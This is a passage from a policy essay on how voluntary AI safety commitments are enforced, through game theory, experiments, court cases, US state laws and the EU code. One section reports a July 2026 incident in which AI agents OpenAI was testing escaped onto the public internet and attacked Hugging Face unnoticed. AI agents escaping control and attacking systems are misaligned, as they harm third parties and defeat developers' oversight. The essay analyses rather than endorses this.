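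They therefore need a shared, public standard by which everyone can tell whether the ruler has kept the rule. If both groups would resist any breach of it, the ruler does best to comply, and the limit becomes self-enforcing. Weingast uses the English revolution of 1688 as an example. The Tories had tolerated the Crown's attacks on the Whigs, but when James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties combined against him. The settlement that followed set out what a monarch must not do, which made it easier for both parties to recognise any later breach.

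This gives a better reason for writing conventions down than the hope that a court will enforce them. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the argument to law in general. They argue that penalties ordinary people can impose, such as refusing to deal with an offender, work only if people share a way of deciding what deserves punishment. Some institution has to be able to state what that shared standard requires. People will support the institution only if its rules apply to everyone and have qualities such as clarity, stability and openness.

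Developers' safety frameworks fall short here because each company writes its own and can revise it. An engineer who thinks her employer has broken its framework must first persuade her colleagues that it has, and resigning alone would hurt her without changing much. *The Enlightened Absolutists* similarly criticizes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company writes, interprets and can rewrite. The essay compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great, whose tolerant policies depended on him. It presents the English settlement after 1688 as a better model, under which the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of its loans, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who broke the bargain.

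### Models of AI races

Economists and game theorists have built more detailed models of competition between developers, but few include voluntary promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, includes them in a simulation of 100 developers who meet in pairs, race towards a large prize and tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. In the model, skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out that developer's winnings.

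With that speed advantage, developers choose safety without any help if the chance of disaster for a developer that always skips safety is above about 78 per cent. If it is below 33 per cent, they do better as a group by taking the risk. In between, they would be better off if everyone worked safely, but competition pushes them towards unsafe work.

The developers in each pair can agree in advance to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A penalty can slow down a developer who breaks it. In the middle range, the most successful strategy was to sign, keep the promise, punish partners who broke it, and race against anyone who refused to sign. This strategy worked well when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher only slightly. When it slowed the punisher as much as the offender, developers who signed and then cheated began to survive. Results were similar when an outside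 institution imposed the penalty.

The word "voluntary" in the title therefore describes the decision to sign. Once a developer has signed, the penalty is its main reason to comply, so the model gives little reason to expect promises to hold when nobody punishes those who break them. The model also counts only the developers' own losses. Members of the public who would share the disaster but not the prize might disagree that a risk Han and colleagues class as worth taking is worth it.

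In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe destroys every developer's business. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Speed improves a lab's odds of becoming the commercial leader, and each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. In the main scenario, the labs spend half of their computing power on making models more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

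If one lab alone slows to the speed the common rule would set, its two rivals slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is only about 27 per cent of the improvement the common rule would bring. If all three merely pledged to follow the rule, each would gain by speeding up again, so Gan concludes that the pledge would not hold.

The percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also runs a version that starts at 25 per cent, in which the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. A more important limitation here is that the labs in Gan's model choose their speeds once and keep to them, so they cannot punish a rival for breaking a pledge. The result is the one expected in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and it does not show what retaliation could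 achieve.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether AI developers that care only about profit could slow down without government intervention so that safety research could catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for such a slowdown that September, which he called "pacing the frontier", and the leaders of several rival companies supported him.

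The model has two firms that can each change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what current knowledge can make safe. Once that firm goes further, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

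The firms' behaviour depends on how dangerous it is to go beyond that limit. If the danger is small, they race, and no threat can keep them both at the safe pace permanently. If it is large, permanent racing is no longer stable, because even a firm whose rival always races gains by pausing for a while. In between, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms prefer pacing, as in the stag hunt, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one numerical example, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing earned about 1.5 per cent less than it would have by racing from the start.

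Except when the danger is high, the threat of permanent racing can sustain pacing if and only if both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing together. This condition is weaker than the inequality above, which also requires patience, because Fudenberg and Koh begin by assuming that each firm sees what the other is doing and can respond at once. A firm that cheats therefore never gets T for a full round.

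Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress until they release a product. Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm can keep its work secret for six months. By racing in secret, it can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Even if the rival races from then on, it cannot close the gap. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the period of secrecy is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, as METR has done, could shorten that period.

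High danger makes pacing stable however long the secrecy lasts, because going too far is then a bad bet even for a developer that cheats. So a developer's willingness to hold back may depend less on its promise than on how dangerous it believes its AI models are. Two developers who disagree about the danger may face different payoffs. The model does not cover this case, or races with more than two firms.

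### How people behave when nobody has to enforce the rule

The models so far mostly assume that people pursue their own gain, or copy those who do well. Experiments suggest that many people will also pay to punish someone who has let a group down. The best-known evidence is an experiment with 240 students in Zurich, which Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. The students played in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member, so the group received 1.6 units in total while the contributor lost a net 0.6. The groups changed after every round, and no two students met twice.

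In half of the rounds, students could see what the others had contributed and then pay one unit to take three units away from someone. A selfish player would never do this, since strangers would benefit if the punished player contributed more afterwards. Yet 84 per cent of the students punished at least once, usually choosing people who had contributed less than the average. In the last round with punishment, more than three-quarters of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 units, while in the last round without it about three-quarters contributed 5 or fewer.

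This is good evidence that a group can enforce a rule without an external enforcer, but the conditions were favourable. Everyone knew exactly what everyone else had contributed, and punishment cost its target three times as much as it cost the punisher. Han and colleagues' simulations suggest that this cost ratio matters a great deal. Someone trying to punish an AI developer may not know exactly what the developer has done, and may not be able to impose a loss much larger than their own.

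In an experiment on the motives behind cooperation, published in 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked 44 students how much they would contribute to a similar project for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half gave more when others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did. Most of the rest matched the others up to a point and then cut back.

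The payoffs made this a prisoner's dilemma, but half of the students treated it like a stag hunt, contributing more when their partners did. That is encouraging for promises that depend on mutual trust, but free riders remain a problem. If 30 per cent of people never contribute, a student has only about a 34 per cent chance of getting three partners who are not free riders. Many of the conditional cooperators also gave slightly less than the average they were responding to, which helps explain why contributions in such experiments tend to shrink from round to round.

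Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a situation closer to AI development. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but the more often it had chosen unsafe development, the more likely it was to lose everything. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

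The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that cautious people would choose safety more often. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that people responded to their rivals. If a participant was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were about 80 per cent higher after an unsafe move by the rival. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on which other variables the analysis included.

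Since Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their main hypotheses had failed, another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them. The game also differs from a safety promise. Participants promised nothing, and two companies that both chose unsafe development earned more in each round than two that both chose safety, so participants had little reason to want joint restraint except to protect their own winnings. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with AI language models as the players and extends it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than people had.

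### Changing a convention, and voting to defend one

Conventions can also change because a minority refuses to follow them. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues published a study of ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Members repeatedly met in pairs, looked at a photograph of a face and suggested a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they did not. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people told to insist on a different one. Almost everyone else kept the old name when these people made up less than about a quarter of the group, but most of the group switched when they made up a quarter or more.

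Centola and colleagues studied a pure coordination convention, in which participants had no reason to prefer one name to another and lost nothing by switching once enough others had switched. Their result therefore doesn't show that two determined companies out of six could change the industry's habits, for better or worse. A precaution that delays a valuable product is harder to spread, because each company might still prefer that only its rivals adopt it. The threshold for such a precaution could be well above a quarter, and the experiment gives no way to estimate it.

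Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested whether voters would act as the enforcers that Weingast's theory requires. In a study published in 2020, they had about 1,700 Americans choose between pairs of imaginary candidates who differed in party and policies. Some of the candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or prosecuting critical journalists. Candidates who did so lost 11.7 per cent of their vote share on average. The loss was only 3.5 per cent in pairs resembling those in real elections, where the candidates belong to different parties and disagree on policy.

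Most of these voters could probably recognise an attack on democracy, but a clear rule was not enough to make them punish one. They also had to care more about the rule than about their party or the policies they wanted. Customers of AI companies may face a similar choice between a developer that keeps its promises and one with a better product. A penalty of 3.5 per cent could decide a close election, but a company with a large market lead could easily withstand it.

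### From students to companies

In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter published results from a version of the punishment experiment run with students in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, students punished generous contributors as well as those who gave little, and the chance to punish raised cooperation much less. The Zurich result therefore depends partly on what people in a place already regard as fair. Rivals might similarly resent an AI developer that holds back if they feel that it makes them look bad.

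Companies also differ from individuals. The Zurich students punished partly out of anger, and they spent their own money. A company's managers spend other people's money, take advice from lawyers and may have to justify costly retaliation to shareholders, which could make them less likely to punish on principle. But companies keep records and deal with the same few rivals for years, while the Zurich students met each partner only once, so companies may find it easier to retaliate when it serves their interests.

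Small stakes are probably the more serious limitation. In ultimatum games, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse unfair offers when the sum is small. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the game in villages in north-east India with sums of up to 20,000 rupees, a very large amount for the participants, and reported in 2011 that refusals almost disappeared at the highest stakes. If people are less willing to give up money for a principle when the sum is larger, experiments with small sums will overstate how readily staff or investors would give up a fortune to punish a developer. Graham and Svolik's respondents chose between imaginary candidates, so they gave up nothing.

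The experiments are better evidence of which kinds of behaviour exist than of how common each kind is. Many people cooperate when others do, and some will punish at their own expense. But there is no good reason to expect exactly half of AI developers to be conditional cooperators, or a quarter of them to be enough to change an industry. No experimenter can afford to offer participants a gain close to that from leading in AI, so laboratory results are least informative about restraint when T, the payoff from defecting while others cooperate, is very large.

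## What courts and legislatures do with unenforced rules

A developer that would break a promise to its rivals might still keep it if a court could fine it for a breach. People have asked judges in Britain, Canada and the United States to enforce conventions, and the judges have nearly always declined to enforce a convention as such, though they have sometimes found a law with a similar effect.

### Using a law that already exists

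By convention, British ministers defend cabinet decisions in public and keep disagreements private. Richard Crossman, a minister under Harold Wilson from 1964 to 1970, kept a diary of those disagreements. University of London's *A Classic Case in Public Law* (2014) explains that he intended to publish it, partly to give a realistic account of how government worked. He died in 1974. The Cabinet Secretary refused to clear the first volume, but the *Sunday Times* printed extracts without his consent in January 1975, and the Attorney General asked the High Court to stop further publication.

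Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice, applied the law on breach of confidence, which courts already used to protect marital and commercial secrets. He did not treat the convention as a law that the publishers, Jonathan Cape, had broken. Under his test, quoted in the case summary *Attorney-General v Jonathan Cape Ltd*, the Attorney General had to show that publication would breach a confidence, that the public interest required the court to prevent it, and that no other public interest was more compelling. The convention mattered because it explained why cabinet discussions were confidential.

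The government lost anyway. The discussions were about ten years old, and Widgery did not believe that publishing them would make the ministers of 1975 less frank with each other. King's College London's *Case Comment* notes that the court kept the power to restrain publication in another case. The New Zealand Press Association's *Crossman Diaries* therefore went too far when it said the ruling had "exploded" the claim that cabinet discussions in general are secret. In 1976 a committee under Lord Radcliffe recommended that former ministers wait fifteen years before publishing such material, and relied on their honour to make them do so.

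The Supreme Court found a different legal route in 2019. Boris Johnson had advised the Queen to prorogue (suspend) Parliament for five weeks shortly before Britain was due to leave the European Union. By convention the monarch follows such advice, so the convention protected Johnson rather than Parliament. The High Court in London thought the matter too political for judges, while Scotland's highest civil court held the suspension unlawful.

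All eleven Supreme Court judges who heard the two appeals, known as *Miller* and *Cherry*, ruled against the government. They relied on the legal principles that Parliament makes the law and that ministers answer to it. A suspension that stops Parliament from doing this work is unlawful unless the government has a reasonable justification, and Johnson's government had offered none for suspending it for five weeks. The suspension therefore had no legal effect, and MPs returned the next day.

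John Finnis argued that the judges had taken over a question that belonged to political convention. Whether or not he was right, the case shows that courts can start reviewing a power that was long beyond their reach. Legislatures can also restrict review. In 2022 Parliament barred courts from reviewing decisions to dissolve it before an election, but not decisions to prorogue it.

### The Canadian judges who declared a convention

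In 1981 Canada still needed the British Parliament to change important parts of its constitution. Pierre Trudeau's government wanted to end this arrangement and add a charter of rights, but eight of the ten provinces objected to the plan. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Patriation Reference*, the Supreme Court found on 28 September that the government could legally proceed without the provinces' consent, but that doing so would breach a constitutional convention where the plan affected their powers.

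Seven of the nine judges agreed on the law and six on the convention, with four judges in both majorities. The six applied the Jennings test and found that no amendment changing provincial powers had passed over an affected province's objection. They concluded that the federal government needed "a substantial degree" of provincial consent but didn't specify a number. According to a summary of the judgment, *Resolution to amend the Constitution*, they held that the penalties for ignoring a convention "rest with institutions of government other than courts".

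Trudeau could lawfully have gone ahead. But his opponents could now quote the country's highest court against him, and he would have had to ask British MPs to help him breach a convention the court had just confirmed. He reopened negotiations, and that November nine provinces agreed to a revised plan. Quebec did not, and courts later rejected its claim to a veto. The new constitution took effect in April 1982.

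The judges gave everyone the shared reference point required by Weingast's theory, without imposing any penalty. Their ruling worked because the provinces, the British Parliament and Canadian voters could all put pressure on Trudeau. Critics of an AI developer cannot get a similar ruling from an American federal court, because those courts decide disputes between parties and do not give advisory opinions.

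### Two statutes with opposite results

Whether courts will enforce a convention that has been written into a statute depends largely on the wording. In the first *Miller* case, in January 2017, the Supreme Court held by eight votes to three that ministers needed an Act of Parliament to begin leaving the EU. The Scottish government argued that such an Act also required the Scottish Parliament's consent, because the Sewel convention had been part of the Scotland Act since 2016.

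All eleven judges rejected this argument. The Scotland Act introduces the convention with the words "it is recognised", which the judges read as acknowledging it without making it a legal rule. They reasoned that Parliament would have used other words if it had wanted courts to decide what counted as normal. They added that judges are "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions". Westminster later passed the Brexit legislation without the Scottish Parliament's consent.

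The American case of *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020) went the other way. Americans formally choose their president through electors, who by long custom vote for the candidate who won their state. In 2016 three Washington State electors pledged to Hillary Clinton voted instead for Colin Powell, hoping to encourage other electors to desert Donald Trump. The state fined them $1,000 each under a law against breaking such pledges. They argued that the Constitution left them free to choose.

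The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fines. Justice Kagan relied on the states' constitutional power to appoint electors and on practice since the early republic. Electors had cast only about 180 faithless votes out of more than 23,000, and over a third of the faithless votes came in 1872, when a candidate died before the electors met. The custom helped the judges interpret the Constitution, but the penalty came from Washington's statute. In a state with no such law, an elector can still ignore the state's popular vote and face only criticism.

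The Scotland Act described what Parliament normally does, while Washington State's law required presidential electors to vote a certain way and set a fine for those who didn't. Anyone reading a law about AI developers' promises therefore has to check whether it only describes what developers normally do or requires it under penalty.

### When a broken promise is deception

Some law already applied to developers' promises before any legislature mentioned safety frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

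Privacy policies are the closest precedent for voluntary AI safety commitments. American websites began publishing them in the 1990s, although no general federal law required it, and the FTC then treated broken privacy promises as deception. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. It did so in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. Since a president can now dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will, the agency's willingness to bring such cases may also depend on the president.

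This law works best on false statements about the present. A developer that falsely claims to supervise its tests around the clock has misled people. But if it sincerely promises to delay a dangerous model and changes its mind a year later, the promise was not false when the company made it. The statement must also have mattered to customers, and someone choosing a chatbot to help with spreadsheets has probably never read the developer's policy on biological weapons.

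A policy is even harder to enforce when the company reserves the right to change it, because readers who know it may change have less reason to feel deceived when it does. The reservation isn't a complete defence. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, of changing its privacy policy and then renting out data it had collected under the old one. Gateway settled. But a developer that weakens its safety framework before training its next model isn't applying new terms to something customers gave it under the old ones. It would run a greater legal risk by leaving the old text online while quietly doing less.

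Investors can also sue over false or misleading statements, even if they bought their shares privately. They must generally prove that the statement was important, that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. Statements of vague ideals rarely meet this standard. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 over breaches of the company's ethics code, shareholders sued, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim because such codes are "inherently aspirational". By contrast, a judge let shareholders sue the coal company Massey Energy over specific claims it had made about its safety record before an explosion killed 29 miners, and the case settled for $265 million.

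So deception law gives companies a reason to make their promises vaguer, which is the opposite of what a convention needs.

### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but concludes that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations.

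Each such company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill's official summary omits the words "comply with", but they appear in the operative text and in the codified version, California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The law also makes a company's failure to follow its own framework a violation in itself. This makes SB 53 much closer to Washington's law on electors than to the Scotland Act.

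The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. It must not punish staff who work on safety incidents for reporting a violation to the state's Attorney General. An engineer who suspects a breach therefore no longer has to persuade her colleagues before someone with power will listen.

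Under SB 53, the company still chooses what to promise. The law requires its framework to describe how it sets thresholds and applies precautions, but sets no minimum for either. The company can change the framework at any time, even to weaken a precaution, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

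*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this flexibility on the grounds that companies hold much of the expertise and a legislature that sets rules too early may set bad ones. On this view, SB 53 is a way to gather evidence for later laws. That seems a fair defence of a first statute, though it depends on someone checking what the companies report.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company at the law's revenue threshold takes in that much in about eighteen hours. The statute doesn't define whether a breach that lasts three months counts as one violation or many. Federal law overrides the statute, as does any contract between a developer and the federal government that strictly conflicts with it.

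New York and Illinois have copied most of this design. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frameworks that describe the company's methods "in detail", raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million, and creates an office that can write further rules. The bill that legislators first passed, in June 2025, would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version, negotiated with the governor, has no such ban.

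Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its requirement of yearly independent audits as a significant step beyond the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the findings. The auditor must report any material departures from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

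In the repeated game, audits make detection more likely, which may matter more than a fine of this size. From 2027, developers must file a disclosure statement identifying themselves and their owners, but the duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor do not begin until 1 January 2028.

### California's first tests

The first dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model and that the company had not applied them. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

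A second accusation followed in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers four categories of risk, which are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company committed to giving each new model a risk tier in all four. The Midas Project found no tiers in the published safety reports for three releases between June and September. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

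According to the Midas Project, the older document has no assessment for loss of control, and that reply does not explain why. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 separately requires a company to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework. Neither accusation has led to a known penalty. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that the law lets companies choose their own rules and then requires them to follow those rules. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, his organisation complains that companies are writing the standards others judge them by.

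SB 53 largely did not cover a more serious event in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, regards this gap as a mistake. A developer must report a loss of control within 15 days if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, it must report only if the harm is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, or if a model deceived its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of such harm. In August, OpenAI argued that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

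California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI and served it with a subpoena in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

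Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. No court has ruled on these claims.

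If Bonta can prove them, his case would rest on a specific statement about what the company was doing at the time, which deception law handles well. The older laws may also be stronger than SB 53. Unfair competition carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the penalties for 400 violations could match SB 53's maximum for one, and OpenAI has many users in California. A judge could also order the company to change how it tests its models, which SB 53 does not provide for when a company breaches its framework.

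### The European code

The European Union imposed legal duties first and then added a code of practice. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code as voluntary guidance on how companies can meet the duties.

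A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework, carry it out, and send it to the EU's AI Office together with a report on each model. It has to publish summaries only if doing so would help assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show by other means that it meets the same duties.

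This makes commitments harder to weaken than in California. A developer can rewrite its framework, but European officials can still ask whether the new version reduces the risks enough. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how the Commission will use it. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that officials have the expertise they need, and warn that companies' discretion and their influence over standards could weaken the rules.

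| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must publish | Framework; risk summaries for new models | The same, with more detail in the framework | The same, plus audit findings | Summaries where needed; full documents go to the AI Office |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, if it signs; the Act's duties apply anyway |
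| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure in 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | Duties in August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### Export controls as a substitute for a safety law

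The US government has shown that it can stop a model without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses this alongside an executive order of the same month, which proposed "voluntary" government access to top models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

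Losing its best models for nearly three weeks probably cost Anthropic far more than a $1 million fine would have, but the government did not need to show that Anthropic had broken a promise. An external enforcer strengthens a promise only if keeping it is a reasonably good way to avoid the penalty. If officials can withdraw a model regardless of what its developer has promised, the developer has a strong reason to stay on good terms with them but not much more reason to follow its framework. Such pressure could even weaken a commitment if officials wanted something the framework ruled out.

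### Promises that still have no enforcer

California can now enforce large developers' safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois will soon be able to. This includes a promise to pause development or withhold a dangerous model, but only while the promise remains in the framework. In all three states, a company can remove the promise and publish its reasons. A promise not to weaken the framework when it becomes expensive therefore has no enforcer in the United States. In Europe it is partly enforceable, because the EU AI Act's own duties still apply if a company weakens its framework.

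The three state laws apply to the promises made to the White House in 2023 and at Seoul in 2024 if a company has copied them into its framework or made misleading claims about how it manages catastrophic risk. They do not apply to the 2023 promises on bias and privacy research, because the frameworks these laws require concern only catastrophic risk. The laws do not require signatories with revenue below $500 million to publish or follow a framework. The September 2026 accord mentions future law but does not make its own terms enforceable.

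In all three states, only the Attorney General can seek penalties when a developer breaks its framework, and the Attorney General may decline to act. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their Acts. A developer that slowed down because a rival had promised to do the same could not use these laws to recover its losses from the delay.

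## What voluntary programmes in other industries achieved

Companies in other industries have made similar promises for decades, long enough for researchers to check what followed. Like AI developers, and unlike monarchs, they have rivals, and keeping their promises usually costs them money.

### Responsible Care and pollution

The American chemical industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent to 14 per cent during the 1980s, and people who didn't live near a plant tended to judge all chemical companies alike. One company's accident could therefore hurt the rest, so the association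 made the programme a condition of membership.

Members took on more than 100 management practices but chose their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could arguably have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association, whose approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a member for persistent failure but had never done so.

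King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry.

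Companies with dirtier facilities than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, but members did not. Because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, a member could still truthfully report great progress. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen" that protects bad companies from pressure by making them look the same as good ones.

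King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had failed to help than that it had done harm. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully. The evidence of slower improvement was also no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, a method that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

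Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that no database records. To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for factors that influence a company's decision to join but don't directly affect pollution at a given plant. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of their study, gives an example. If Dow comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the whole company has more reason to join, but that pressure doesn't directly affect pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

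The published study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants owned by Responsible Care members polluted 15.9 per cent more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the sample fell by 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of decline.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The method assumes that companies don't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another, though some surely do. In the earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, most analyses showed no significant difference and only some showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent. But neither version found that joining reduced pollution on average.

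### Accidents, and the arrival of outside certifiers

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They compared 2,963 members' and non-members' plants over the same years and estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large.

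A company that has an explosion loses equipment, production and perhaps workers, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from ordinary pollution. Members therefore had their own reasons to use what they learned about preventing accidents. An AI developer similarly has a strong interest in preventing the theft of its model's weights, but it has less to lose than the public does if a model it releases helps someone make a weapon.

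The safety benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, studied 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up with its members.

The association had meanwhile tried to make its members' promises easier to check. Members were supposed to publish their safety and environmental policies. In 1992 a consumer organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 facilities and asked nine questions about those policies. According to Li and colleagues, 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other chemical companies in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing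 and able to provide the information.

In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. An industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) pointed to new third-party checks when asked about King and Lenox's findings. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round.

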